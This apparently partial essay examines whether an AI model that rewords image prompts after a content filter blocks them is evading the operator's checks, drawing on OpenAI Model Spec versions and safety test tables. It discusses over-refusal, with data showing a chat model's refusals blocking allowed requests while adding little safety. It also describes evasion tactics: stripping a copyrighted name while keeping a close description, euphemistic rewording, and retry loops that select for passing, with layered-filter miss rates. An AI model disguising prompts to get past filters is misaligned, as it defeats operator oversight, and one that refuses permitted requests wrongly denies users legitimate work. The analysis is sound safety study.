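The conclusion follows if evading a check means knowingly getting something past it that the operator has decided to stop. Sometimes all four premises are true. Suppose a parent asks for the famous cartoon mouse, and the filter blocks the request with a message that the policy forbids copyrighted characters. If the assistant deletes the name, keeps a close description and delivers the same mouse, it has evaded the check. But each premise can also be false, and the argument doesn't apply to rewriting a request in advance, because the filter hasn't rejected anything yet.

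### Whether a rejection is the operator's decision

The operator writes the policy, picks a filter and sets the score at which it blocks. A classifier scores the history teacher's prompt for a field hospital, and nobody at the company looks at it. When forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests an accurate filter rejects can be for pictures that the operator's own rules allow.

A defender of the premise can reply that the operator switched the filter on knowing it would make mistakes, so the assistant must respect even a mistaken block. On this view, the assistant can tell the user it thinks the filter is wrong, but it isn't entitled to work around the block.

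OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives this reply some support. OpenAI announced the newest version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from it warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself. An assistant comes close to what the passage warns against if it rewords a prompt because it has decided that OpenAI would really have allowed the picture.

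A prompt filter rejects a particular text, which doesn't always mean that the picture is forbidden in any wording. Google's sample error message for Imagen suggests rephrasing, and OpenAI tells developers to change the prompt or input images before they resubmit. An assistant that supplies a new wording therefore isn't necessarily defying the operator. But the invitation to rephrase doesn't extend to pictures that the policy forbids.

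OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also ranks instructions by their source. In the October 2025 version, the company's fundamental rules come first, followed by its system-level rules, the developer's instructions and the user's. Output from tools, such as an image generator, has no authority by default, and the assistant should treat it as information. Mowshowitz found this ranking essentially unchanged in the 2026 version.

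On this view, the assistant isn't bound to stop when it gets a rejection message, or to try again when advised to rephrase. The October 2025 version gives tool output some authority when the user would want the assistant to follow it, as with the instructions in a programmer's project files. But a user can't pass on a permission that the operator has withheld.

It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a rejection is evidence that the policy forbids the picture. The strength of that evidence depends on the request. The 2025 Spec bans extreme gore in text and pictures, except in historical and other suitable contexts. A bloody bandage in 1916 is hardly extreme gore, and the context is historical, so the filter was probably wrong to reject the teacher's request. If it had rejected a request for a sexual picture of a real person, the assistant would have little reason to doubt the rejection.

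### What the assistant knows

Some assistants are not told that a filter blocked the request. In the game developer's loop, the program received the error and asked GPT to rephrase the description, so the model could have treated the job as ordinary editing. In other cases the assistant sees an error such as IMAGE_OTHER, which reports a failure but not its cause.

An assistant that can't identify a violation can't be deliberately disguising it. That makes it less culpable but doesn't make another attempt a good idea. The assistant can still stop or ask the user. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that when something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the newest Spec calls for the model to state its assumption or ask rather than decide silently.

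One of the Spec's examples is an agent that pays bills automatically but checks with the user if the payee's bank details have changed. The user gave permission with ordinary bills in mind, and new bank details suggest that this bill may not be ordinary. A content rejection is a similar warning. An assistant can reasonably retry after a server timeout without asking, because a timeout isn't a warning of this kind.

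Developers can also keep an assistant ignorant by having the application remove the reason for a block before passing on the error. The assistant will then never knowingly disguise a violation, however many forbidden images its rewordings get past the filter. The developer is the one who knows what is happening and should be held responsible.

### Whether it is still the same picture

Suppose a builder submits plans for a five-bedroom house in a district that allows four bedrooms, and the planning office refuses them. The builder could remove a bedroom and apply again, or keep the same layout, label the fifth bedroom a "study" and sell the house with a bed in that room. The office's records would show a refusal followed by an approved plan in both cases, but only the first house would keep to the four-bedroom limit.

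Rewording a request to show a clean bandage changes the picture, but deleting the mouse's name while keeping a close description still asks for essentially the same picture under different wording.

Changing a label can also be honest. Suppose the fifth room was always going to be a study, and the builder labeled it a bedroom by mistake. Correcting the label doesn't change the house, but it gives the office a better description of it. The assistant does the same when it changes "shooting star" to "meteor" in the prompt for a school at night.

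Now suppose the plan was accurate and the office mistook a bathroom for a fifth bedroom. The builder erases the bathroom from the drawing, gets approval and builds it anyway. The house complies with the rules, but the office approved a drawing of a different house. A builder who makes a habit of this will eventually do it with a house that breaks the rules.

An assistant can use this distinction even when it doesn't know whether a block was a mistake. It can ask whether the new prompt describes the likely picture more accurately than the old one. A more accurate prompt makes the filter more likely to accept a permitted picture and to catch a forbidden one, while a euphemism makes both more likely to pass. After a rejection, the assistant should clarify the prompt or change the picture, and avoid wording that merely makes the picture harder to recognize.

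This won't always get an honest user their picture. A crude filter may block the theater group's poster because of the word "blood", even if the prompt clearly explains that the blood is fake. The assistant would then have to propose a different poster or tell the user it can't make this one.

A related rule in OpenAI's 2025 Spec treats forbidden content in the assistant's own answers as forbidden even when it is disguised, for example in a cipher or as text written backwards. The rule doesn't mention prompts for an image generator, but the same reasoning applies to them, so leaving out the mouse's name makes no difference if the prompt still produces the forbidden mouse.

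An assistant can avoid the charge of evasion by changing the picture a lot, but then it may be making a choice that belongs to the user. It might predict that the theater group would accept a poster without blood, though the blood may be the point of a poster for a vampire comedy. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the 2026 Spec tells the model not to treat such a prediction as "a decision the user has already made". The passage is about what users would want on reflection, such as not sending an angry email, but it applies to the theater group too.

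### Whether the wording got it through

A reworded prompt can pass for reasons unrelated to its wording. The generator may have produced a milder image this time, or the filter may have returned a different result for nearly the same material. In the comic-making app with the PG13 button, for example, the original prompt passed too.

If the prompt filter misses the disguised mouse, a filter that examines the finished picture may still recognize it and block the picture.

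OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 can be used to estimate how much protection this gives. In instant mode, the image layer alone caught 87.3% of the forbidden pictures, and the prompt and image layers together missed 3.9%. If rewording had made the prompt layer miss everything without changing the pictures, the share missed would have risen to 12.7%. The image layer would still have stopped most of the forbidden pictures, but more than three times as many would have got through.

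Even if the later check caught every such case, the assistant would still have disguised forbidden requests to get them past the prompt filter.

### Evasion by aim and by effect

People who argue about retries sometimes mean different things by "evasion". An assistant evades a filter by effect if its rewording gets the user a picture that the policy forbids and the filter would otherwise have stopped. It evades by aim if it chooses the wording to get past the filter, whether or not the policy allows the picture.

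Evasion by effect and evasion by aim can occur separately. An assistant that mistakes a block for a technical fault may tidy up the prompt and deliver a forbidden picture without trying to deceive anyone, which is evasion by effect alone. If an assistant disguises the forbidden mouse but the image check catches it, that is evasion by aim alone. Disguising a picture that the policy allowed is also evasion by aim alone, because no forbidden picture gets out.

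The operator can measure the effects of rewording without knowing the assistant's intent. But if the original wording would have passed on a second attempt, the rewording didn't cause the filter's failure.

Knowing the assistant's aim helps predict what it will do next. An assistant that misread an error may stop rewording requests once the error message is clearer, while one that disguises prompts to get past a filter may also try to get around other checks. The newest Spec has two relevant rules. Mowshowitz describes a new note that the model should not circumvent restrictions through delegation or indirect action, and Cornelißen reports that it should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI wrote the second rule for human oversight of AI, and it is debatable whether that includes an ordinary content filter. The note about indirect action fits a disguised image prompt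 better, since the assistant is using the image generator to make a picture that it is not allowed to supply itself.

It is hard to tell from a single rewording what an assistant is trying to do, because "make this milder" and "make this pass" can lead to the same sentence. A tester could learn more by telling the assistant that the filter checks only the finished picture. Disguising the words would then be pointless, so an assistant that had been using euphemisms to get past the filter should either change the picture or give up. If it kept using euphemisms, it was probably phrasing things politely out of habit.

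Evasion may also come from the retry loop rather than from the assistant's aim. A program that has a model rephrase a prompt until a version passes is selecting for getting past the filter, even if the model is only writing a milder description each time. A cap on retries limits this selection, and a check that the final version still follows the policy would make the program select for compliance as well.

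### An assistant that judges and one that only forwards

One way to keep an assistant from helping forbidden requests get past a filter is to have it refuse them first. For 4o image generation in March 2025, OpenAI tested the whole system on three sets of prompts, with and without the chat model's refusals. In the table, "safe" is the score for avoiding forbidden pictures, and "accepted" is the score for not refusing allowed requests.

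| Test prompts | Safe, filters only | Safe, with refusals | Accepted, filters only | Accepted, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Generated automatically | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Based on real-world use | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

The outside testers were trying to defeat the safeguards, but refusals on their prompts reduced acceptance far more than they improved safety. The tradeoff was even worse on the automatically generated prompts, where safety rose by 0.6 percentage points and acceptance fell by 6.9.

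On the prompts based on real-world use, both scores moved by only 0.3 points. The adversarial sets probably contain many more requests near the policy's boundary, where a cautious model refuses acceptable requests along with forbidden ones. For ordinary users, the chat model's caution therefore blocks a much smaller share of acceptable requests than it does in the adversarial tests, but it also adds very little protection.

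The drop in acceptance also depends on the subject. For 364 erotic-content prompts from the human testing, the refusals raised the safety score from 0.971 to 0.979 and lowered acceptance from 0.912 to 0.884, a much smaller drop than for the testers' prompts as a whole.

OpenAI's test doesn't cover cases where the chat model approves a request and a filter then blocks it. The rejection is a second opinion on a picture the assistant has already judged acceptable. If the assistant decides that the filter must be wrong because the picture still seems fine, it counts its first judgment twice. It has better grounds for rewording the prompt if it notices something new, such as an ambiguous phrase that could have triggered the filter by mistake.

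A leaked instruction attributed to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, found on a web page titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, divides the work the opposite way. It is unconfirmed, so it is better evidence of how an operator could design an assistant than of how Google did. Under the instruction, the assistant must "pass the request" and leave the judging to the image tool. It may not make moral or safety judgments about a picture's subject, and refusing on those grounds is a "critical failure". The stated reasons are that depicting something doesn't endorse it and that a separate safety system handles image requests.

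In this design the assistant outputs a short tag instead of an image prompt, and the image model receives the whole conversation, so the assistant has almost nothing to reword. If it output a second tag after a rejection, the image model would receive the same conversation plus the failed attempt. The assistant could still influence the picture through its own chat messages, but it couldn't remove the user's words from the image model's input.

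The drawback is that the image tool has to catch every forbidden request by itself. The instruction also bans refusals that begin with phrases such as "I cannot generate", so an assistant that followed it too literally might avoid the plainest way of telling the user that the tool had refused.

Evasion by effect is most likely when an assistant writes the image prompt but leaves all the judging to the filter. The assistant then controls what the filter reads and has no reason of its own to stop. The developers' retry loops work roughly this way. An operator could reduce the risk by having the assistant judge the picture before each retry, or by sending the user's original words to the filter with every new prompt.

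### What the user should learn

The clearest published standards for how an assistant should handle these requests are in OpenAI's Model Spec. They describe what OpenAI wants, which may differ from what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for model behavior and partly a target for future training. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI still warns in the newest version that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

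Softening a blocked picture is often partial compliance, because the user gets some of what they asked for. Under the 2025 Spec, an assistant that can't fulfill an instruction should say so, then follow the remaining instructions or decline. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a sexually explicit story. In the approved reply, the assistant explains that it can't be explicit and then writes a milder story. In another example, a user wants a roommate ad that excludes white people, and the assistant offers an ad without the exclusion and explains what it left out.

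The assistant can therefore give the theater group a version of the poster without the fake blood, but it should mention that it removed the blood after the filter rejected the request. Otherwise, the group may think the image generator ignored part of the request.

OpenAI also gives an example of partial compliance that violates the Spec because the user still gets the forbidden help. A user who wants to build a spherical bomb asks for its volume, and the assistant declines to help with a bomb but calculates the volume of an identical sphere. An assistant makes the same mistake when it says it has removed a copyrighted character but delivers the same character, because telling the user about a cosmetic change doesn't make it substantive.

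OpenAI has since put more emphasis on openness. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty in the October update includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, an assistant that doesn't know why a filter blocked a prompt should present its explanation as a guess. The confident theories ChatGPT gave about rejected prompts in the forum threads would not meet that standard.

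Cornelißen describes a further rule for context, which includes tool results. If a user asks how the model used this context, the model should answer fully and correctly. A rejection is a tool result, so a teacher who asks why the soldier's bandage is so clean should learn about the rejection, even if the assistant didn't mention it earlier.

The 2025 Spec forbids the assistant to question users about their intent to decide whether to refuse. The assistant could ask the theater group whether a poster without blood would do, but it shouldn't demand to know why the group wants blood. If the group has already mentioned a vampire comedy, the assistant can pass that on to the filter. This leaves a gap where the policy depends on purpose, as with hateful symbols, because the assistant has to rely on what the user happens to mention.

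### How many attempts the user has authorized

Someone who asks for a picture also authorizes the assistant to write a prompt for it, and presumably to retry if the server is busy. It is less clear whether they have authorized the assistant to make a different picture, or to try six times to make one.

OpenAI added rules on this in September 2025, comparing the assistant to a consultant who works under an agreed scope. The scope covers which intermediate goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. If the assistant can't finish the task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for a wider one. The scope can come from the product's design, so an application could state in advance that it will make one milder attempt after a block. The user would then know what to expect without being asked each time.

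In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI warns that constant requests for confirmation can train users to approve everything automatically. For a small change, it may therefore be better for the assistant to retry without asking and report the change afterward. It should ask first if the change affects something the user specifically requested, or if the block suggests a serious violation.

Each retry also takes time, may cost money and can add a violation to the user's record, which the user can't undo and may not know about. In its rule on controlling side effects, OpenAI tells the assistant to minimize such unwelcome surprises.

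Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 update moved this rule from the highest level of authority to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. A user could therefore tell the assistant to keep trying, however much of their own time and money it takes. That wouldn't permit the assistant to get a forbidden picture past the filter, because users can't override the operator's restrictions.

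### Whose violation it is

When an operator penalizes someone for a blocked prompt, it matters who wrote the prompt. OpenAI's 2025 Spec distinguishes human misuse from AI misbehavior. If a user asks for tips on preventing shoplifting and then uses them to steal, OpenAI treats this as misuse by the user and may act against the account. The passage doesn't cover prompts that the assistant wrote.

Some cases are easy to judge because the user uploaded the image, so the assistant's rewording can't have produced it. For example, under its safeguards for 4o image generation, OpenAI bans users who upload known child sexual abuse images and reports confirmed matches to the US clearinghouse for such material.

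The teacher's case is also easy, but the answer is the opposite. The assistant added blood that the teacher never asked for, so recording a violation on the teacher's account would punish the wrong party. The parent's case falls in between. The parent named the copyrighted mouse, perhaps through an innocent mistake about the rules, but the assistant decided to resubmit a close description without the name. It would be reasonable to count the parent's request once, if at all, and to record the disguised retry as a system fault.

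If the assistant explains the restriction and the user pushes for another attempt, as the CBC and GZERO reporters did, responsibility shifts toward the user, who has knowingly chosen to test the restriction.

When the retry is built into someone else's application, the operator may not be able to see the end user. The 2025 Spec notes that a model used through OpenAI's developer service can't detect whether there is an end user separate from the developer. The requests come in under the developer's account, so penalties are likely to fall on that account first. This seems fair for a hidden retry loop, because the developer chose to build the loop and hide it from users.
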